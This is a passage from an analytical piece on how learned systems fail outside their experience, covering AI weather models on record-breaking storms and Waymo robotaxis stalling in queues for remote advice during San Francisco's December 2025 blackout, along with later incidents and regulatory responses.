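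These results are consistent with the retraining experiment, because weather that breaks a local record can still be within the range of the training data. London first reached 40°C in 2022, but that temperature is normal in a Spanish summer, so a model trained on global data has many examples of it. Zhang and colleagues mention a similar case from 2024, when GraphCast predicted Dubai's unprecedented rainfall well, perhaps because it had learned from comparable weather elsewhere. The retrained models also applied what they had learned in one ocean to storms in another, and failed only on storms stronger than any tropical cyclone in their training data.

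The replies to Zhang and colleagues do not explain that failure either. All the versions of FourCastNet were trained in the same way and tested on the same 20 storms, so a bias toward the average would have affected them all. Only the successful versions had strong tropical cyclones in their training data. They were not exaggerating every storm, since all the versions did equally well on weaker ones.

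Whether a modern ensemble would pass the same test is still an open question. It could at least assign a small probability to a storm stronger than any in its training data, which might be enough for a warning. None of the four papers from October involved retraining a model to test this, and Wessel and colleagues say their results do not rule out a limit on extrapolation.

As with the COVID-19 X-rays, reweighting the training data can't supply missing examples. Sun and colleagues suggest using physics-based models to simulate storms stronger than any on record and adding those to the training data. A learned model would then still depend on the physical equations, because its examples of unprecedented storms would come from them. Zhang and colleagues recommend that weather services keep running physics-based models alongside learned ones. The retraining experiment now supports that recommendation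 more strongly than their own count of broken records does.

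## Robotaxis in the San Francisco blackout of December 2025

On 20 December 2025, a power cut put out traffic lights across nearly a third of San Francisco. Waymo's driverless taxis crossed thousands of dark intersections, but many also stopped in the road to wait for advice from remote staff, who could not keep up with so many requests at once. The cars did signal uncertainty, unlike the sepsis alarm and the image networks that labelled static, which gave no separate sign that their input was unfamiliar.

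### The afternoon and evening of 20 December

Fortune (2025) reported that a fire at a Pacific Gas and Electric substation cut power to 130,000 homes and businesses. Waymo designs its cars to treat a dead traffic light as a four-way stop, where every driver stops and then takes a turn. Human drivers learn the same rule. In some cases a Waymo car also requests confirmation from a remote agent that it is safe to go, and it stays stopped until the agent answers.

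The times below come from two filings with the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), one of the two state agencies that issue permits for robotaxis. Waymo (2026) gave its account on 30 January, and the city replied two weeks later in *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (SFMTA, 2026).

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:00 PM | The first traffic lights go dark |
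| 2:20 PM | Firefighters reach the substation, where a Waymo car is blocking traffic |
| 3:00 PM | Waymo begins returning cars to the depot because some of its own buildings have lost power |
| 5:00 PM | Requests for confirmation rise well above their usual number |
| 5:14 PM | An ambulance sets out, and a stalled Waymo car delays it by 40 minutes |
| 5:43 PM | Dispatchers ask Waymo to move a car that is blocking the way to another fire |
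| 5:55 PM | Waymo suspends its rides |
| 6:00 to 8:00 PM | The city receives more reports of robotaxi trouble than at any other time that day |

According to Waymo, its cars had no notable difficulty with dark signals in the first few hours, so the car at the substation may have stopped for another reason. The company doesn't explain why the requests didn't surge until about 5 PM. Evening traffic and nightfall, which comes at about that time in late December, are plausible causes.

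Cars that were already out when rides were suspended still had to reach a depot or a parking space, often through the same dark intersections. This probably explains why the reports peaked after the suspension.

### How many cars stalled

Three days after the outage, Waymo said in *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) that its cars had successfully crossed more than 7,000 dark traffic signals on the day of the blackout. It was slower to give figures for the cars that stopped. At a CPUC conference on 9 January, it claimed that those figures were confidential, and Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) describes the company as tight-lipped.

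Waymo then disclosed some of them in its January filing. Between noon and 11 PM, 829 of its cars were in the blackout area at some point, and they made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes that count as needing outside help under the CPUC's definition. In more than 96% of these stops, the car then drove on by itself.

San Francisco's Board of Supervisors held a public hearing on 2 March. According to the official summary by the county's transportation authority (SFCTA), people had to retrieve at least 63 cars by hand. A Waymo spokesman gave a similar count in KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026), saying that the company's roadside crews or tow trucks retrieved 62 cars and first responders retrieved two. According to the city's filing, first responders moved a car in at least four cases.

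During the blackout, 829 robotaxis made more than 1,500 long stops, an average of just under two each. Both accounts of the hearing give the number of stops as the number of stalled robotaxis.

Some of these stops had nothing to do with dark signals, because the count also includes cars held up by traffic jams. Even if all of them had happened at dark signals, the cars would have crossed more than four dark signals for each long stop. But the count leaves out shorter stops. The San Francisco Taxi Workers Alliance (2026), whose members compete with Waymo, points out that a car can cause a long backup in much less than two minutes. It also complains that Waymo did not disclose how many requests its cars sent, how long the answers took or how long the worst stops lasted. At the hearing, Waymo declined to say how long its cars had obstructed traffic.

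The city counted 42 incidents involving robotaxis between 2 PM and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. In seven of them, a stalled Waymo car blocked a public transit vehicle, and one of those transit vehicles was 41 minutes late. The true number of incidents is probably higher, because city staff had more urgent work than filling in reports.

Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's phone line for first responders 31 times. The calls took two hours and 36 minutes in total, most of it on hold, and one lasted 53 minutes. The city's 911 operators were already handling about 40% more calls than on an average day. The large majority of those 911 calls did not involve robotaxis, but the stalled cars added to the dispatchers' work.

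### Why the fallback failed

Dark traffic lights are rare, but they fit a known pattern, and the right response is easy to state. The cars seem to have handled most of the signals correctly. Waymo does not explain in either of its accounts why a car requests confirmation at one dark signal and not at the next. The company says it introduced the requests as a precaution when it had few cars on the road, and that they had worked well in smaller outages.

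Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) describes the agents who answer questions from its cars. An agent gives advice, and the car's software decides whether to follow it. The agents do not drive the cars or watch them continuously. In February 2026, about 70 agents were on duty worldwide for 3,000 cars, or one for every 43, which can work only if most cars need no help most of the time.

An example with invented figures shows how quickly a queue can form. Ten agents who each clear two requests a minute can handle 20 a minute. If 15 requests arrive each minute, few cars wait long. If 30 arrive, the queue grows by ten cars a minute, so after ten minutes 100 cars are waiting and the next car to join will wait five minutes. If requests then drop back to 15 a minute, the queue shrinks by only five cars a minute and takes another 20 minutes to clear.

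A real queue would grow a little more slowly and eventually level off, because a waiting car sends no further requests. Suppose the fleet has 600 cars and each moving car sends a request every 20 minutes, so the fleet sends 30 requests a minute when every car is moving. Once 200 cars are waiting, the other 400 send 20 requests a minute, which is as many as the agents can answer. The queue then stays at 200 cars, so a third of the fleet is stopped in the road at any moment, and each stop lasts ten minutes.

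Ten agents would be ample if requests were rare and independent. Let N be the number of cars and p the chance that a particular car sends a request in a given minute. Let ρ be the correlation between any two cars, which is zero if a request from one makes a request from the other no more likely. The average number of requests per minute is N × p, and the variance is

variance = N × p × (1 − p) × [ 1 + (N − 1) × ρ ]

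With 800 cars and p = 1/80, the average is 10 requests a minute. If the cars make requests independently, the standard deviation is about 3, so more than 20 requests in one minute would be very unusual. Growth makes this safer, because in a fleet ten times as large the standard deviation falls from 31% of the average to 10%.

A correlation of only 0.01 raises the standard deviation to 94% of the average in the smaller fleet and 89% in the larger one. A bigger fleet evens out requests with separate causes, such as a badly parked van in one street and a fallen branch in another, but has almost no such effect on requests that share a cause. A blackout raises p for every car in the area at once. A company that planned its staffing from ordinary days would see hardly any correlation and could conclude that it had plenty of spare capacity.

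Stanford CIS, a research centre at Stanford's law school, notes that some stalled robotaxis were also blocking others, so staff may have needed to free them in a particular order. That is difficult if the system treats every car as a separate case. Stopping when uncertain is a reasonable fallback for one car on a quiet street, but it works badly for a line of cars at a busy intersection.

Waymo called the outage a "novel challenge", but it knew the size of its fleet and had seen cars request confirmation in smaller outages, so it could have estimated the effect of a citywide one. The city's filing also describes an emergency in June 2025 when dispatchers called Waymo's line five times, for a total of 38 minutes, without an effective response. Philip Koopman, an expert on autonomous vehicle safety at Carnegie Mellon University, called the December stoppage an "operational management failure"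 in Mexico Business News' *California Probes Waymo Robotaxi Stalls After SF Power Outage*. His explanation fits the evidence better than the idea that the cars could not understand a dark traffic light.

### Human drivers on the same streets

There is little evidence about how human drivers coped that night. Waymo attributes some of its long stops to "erratic behavior by other drivers" and to congestion. Police had to direct traffic at some intersections, and the city advised people to stay at home, so human drivers struggled too. The Taxi Workers Alliance relays online comments about near-misses between Waymo cars and human drivers, and one observer's claim that some Waymo cars went through dark intersections without stopping. These reports are second-hand, and the near-misses don't show who was at fault.

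Tesla (2026) told the CPUC that its ride service, in which a human driver supervises the car's driver-assistance software, completed every ride that day without interruption. Tesla competes with Waymo and did not say how many rides there were. None of these filings includes data on crashes or delays among ordinary drivers, so they can't show whether people crossed the dark intersections more safely than Waymo's cars did.

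Human drivers had one clear advantage because they did not need permission to go. A hesitant driver at a dark signal decides within seconds, perhaps badly, without waiting in a citywide queue for approval.

### Waymo's changes

By the end of January, Waymo had set up an alert for sudden increases in requests about dark traffic lights, so that staff could react sooner. It could also mark a whole region as blacked out. Cars there would then identify dark lights with more confidence and send fewer requests.

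Marking a region is a sensible remedy because requests with a shared cause often need the same answer, so one decision can replace hundreds of separate ones. In the invented example, cutting requests from 30 to 15 a minute would prevent the backlog without adding agents.

It also gives people fewer chances to catch a mistake, although their advice can be wrong too. Senator Markey's office (2026) surveyed seven companies, and all said their cars would ignore dangerous advice from remote staff. The office adds that a federal investigation of an incident involving a Waymo car casts doubt on this claim.

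At the hearing, Waymo said it had also trained more people to answer the emergency line and improved its staffing for major incidents, but it would not say how many people it had added. The alert and the blackout marking both concern dead traffic lights, so the system might handle the next blackout well and still struggle with a different emergency.

### Fireworks, floods and building sites

On 4 July 2026, dozens of Waymo cars stalled in the traffic jam that followed the fireworks at the Golden Gate Bridge. The Next Web's *Waymo’s robotaxis stalled, snarled traffic, and drove into fireworks on July 4* (2026) reports that several ran out of battery, and that elsewhere one drove over a lit firework and caught fire. EVwire reports that Waymo blamed heavy traffic and unplanned road closures. One man waited almost two hours before crews removed the stalled cars in front of him.

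Flat batteries, like unanswered requests, are a minor problem in isolation. They become serious when dozens of cars with too little charge are caught in the same long jam.

In floods, some cars had the opposite problem and kept going when they should have stopped. Waymo recalled nearly 4,000 vehicles in May after some drove into flooded roads in Texas. Later that month, cars got stuck in Atlanta despite the new safeguards. In the Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Waymo Atlanta operations paused after robotaxis got stuck in flash floods* (2026), a passenger who works for the newspaper said her car had driven into one flooded road at normal speed. She said it then took the lane with the deeper water under a bridge and got stuck, while other cars were getting through in the shallower one. Waymo said the flooding had started before the official warning, which is one of the signals it uses to prepare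 for bad weather.

San Francisco flooded on 18 November. Downtown received 2.31 inches of rain, the most on that date since 1918, according to Infobae's *Una tormenta histórica inundó San Francisco y dejó robotaxis de Waymo varados* (2026). Waymo had watched the storm approach and reduced the number of cars on the road, and it suspended service shortly after 11 AM. The mayor said at least five cars got stuck. One passenger waited half an hour in a flooded intersection before staff moved the car remotely.

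Five stuck cars is a much better result than the blackout's 60 or so retrievals, though the two events differed in size and kind. Waymo stopped its service at 4 AM on 23 November, before more storms arrived. "Operating responsibly means knowing when to stay off the roads," the company said in the Los Angeles Times' *Waymo pauses service ahead of San Francisco storms* (2026). Stopping the service applies the fallback to the whole fleet instead of a single car. This avoids the queue completely, but only if somebody foresees the event.

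Incidents on freeways had the most serious consequences for Waymo. On 5 November, three of its cars entered a closed construction zone on US Route 101. The next day, another tried to pass highway patrol vehicles that were deliberately slowing traffic. Waymo had already recalled almost 3,900 cars in June over similar failures at construction zones, as CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* reports. Better remote staffing would not have helped if the cars never requested assistance, and they apparently did not detect any need to stop.

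### The response of regulators

San Francisco has little power over robotaxis, because the CPUC and California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) hold most of the authority. Both agencies said soon after the blackout that they were looking into it. As part of a wider review of its rules, the CPUC asked the industry about the stalled cars. It also asked Waymo for its rider safety procedures during disruptions, which the company supplied in May, according to CPUC (2026).

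The city also asked the state to require every operator to submit an emergency plan, with stricter requirements for larger fleets, and to test the plan in exercises with local agencies. It wanted access to data on where cars stop and for how long.

AB 1777, a California law from 2024, gave operators until 1 July 2026 to provide a telephone line on which first responders can reach a person within 30 seconds. The state will also introduce fines in 2028 for robotaxis that obstruct emergency vehicles, according to TuttoTech's *Waymo sospende i robotaxi a San Francisco dopo numerosi blocchi* (2026).

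The strongest action came on 11 November 2026, when the DMV banned Waymo's driverless cars from California's freeways. It called the cars an "imminent hazard to public safety" because they had repeatedly entered active construction zones. The ban will last until Waymo shows it has fixed the problem. *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* (Kelety, 2026) reports that Waymo also stopped its freeway rides in other states.

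US Senator Ed Markey asked the federal road safety agency to investigate the companies' use of remote staff. In July, US Representative Kevin Mullin proposed a law on emergency telephone lines and training for first responders (KQED, *‘Waymo’ Coordination Needed*, 2026). San Francisco's mayor, Daniel Lurie, supported the proposal.

### Ordinary miles and the next earthquake

Waymo reports a good safety record in ordinary driving. By its own comparisons, it has 95% fewer serious crashes and 82% fewer crashes with injuries than human drivers, according to Potter (2026), in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*. An analysis of federal data in the Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026) found that Waymo's crash rate per million miles was falling, although its accidents in Los Angeles tripled in 2025 as it put more cars on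 the road.

Land Line's *California to Waymo* (2026) reports that Waymo was involved in 536 of the 572 autonomous-vehicle crashes in California in 2026 up to 19 November. Waymo's share is high mostly because it owns so many of these cars. Judging whether its cars are more dangerous than others would require knowing how many miles they drove.

Waymo's crash rate doesn't settle the criticism of how its cars behaved in the blackout, because a stopped car that delays an ambulance doesn't count as a crash. Stopping when unsure may even lower the crash rate while making the city's emergency work harder. Waymo's cars also drive more than four million miles a week, so one bad afternoon hardly affects the average, just as a few record-breaking days hardly affect a weather model's score.

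Koopman argued in the Cyprus Mail that after robotaxis failed in a blackout, regulators should demand proof that they can handle an earthquake. Missy Cummings, a robotics professor at George Mason University and former adviser to the federal road safety agency, called for federal rules on remote operations, including backup staff for catastrophic failures. Both want additional permit requirements for fleets above a certain size, which makes sense if the main danger is a single cause making many cars fail at once.

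An earthquake would be harder for robotaxis than the blackout in several ways. There would be no forecast, so a company could not take its cars off the road the night before. The earthquake could also cut communications between the cars and their remote agents, so that even a large backup team could not reach the cars. In the blackout, one rule covered every dark traffic light, but a street with rubble, a gas leak and a fire engine coming the wrong way might need a decision of its own.
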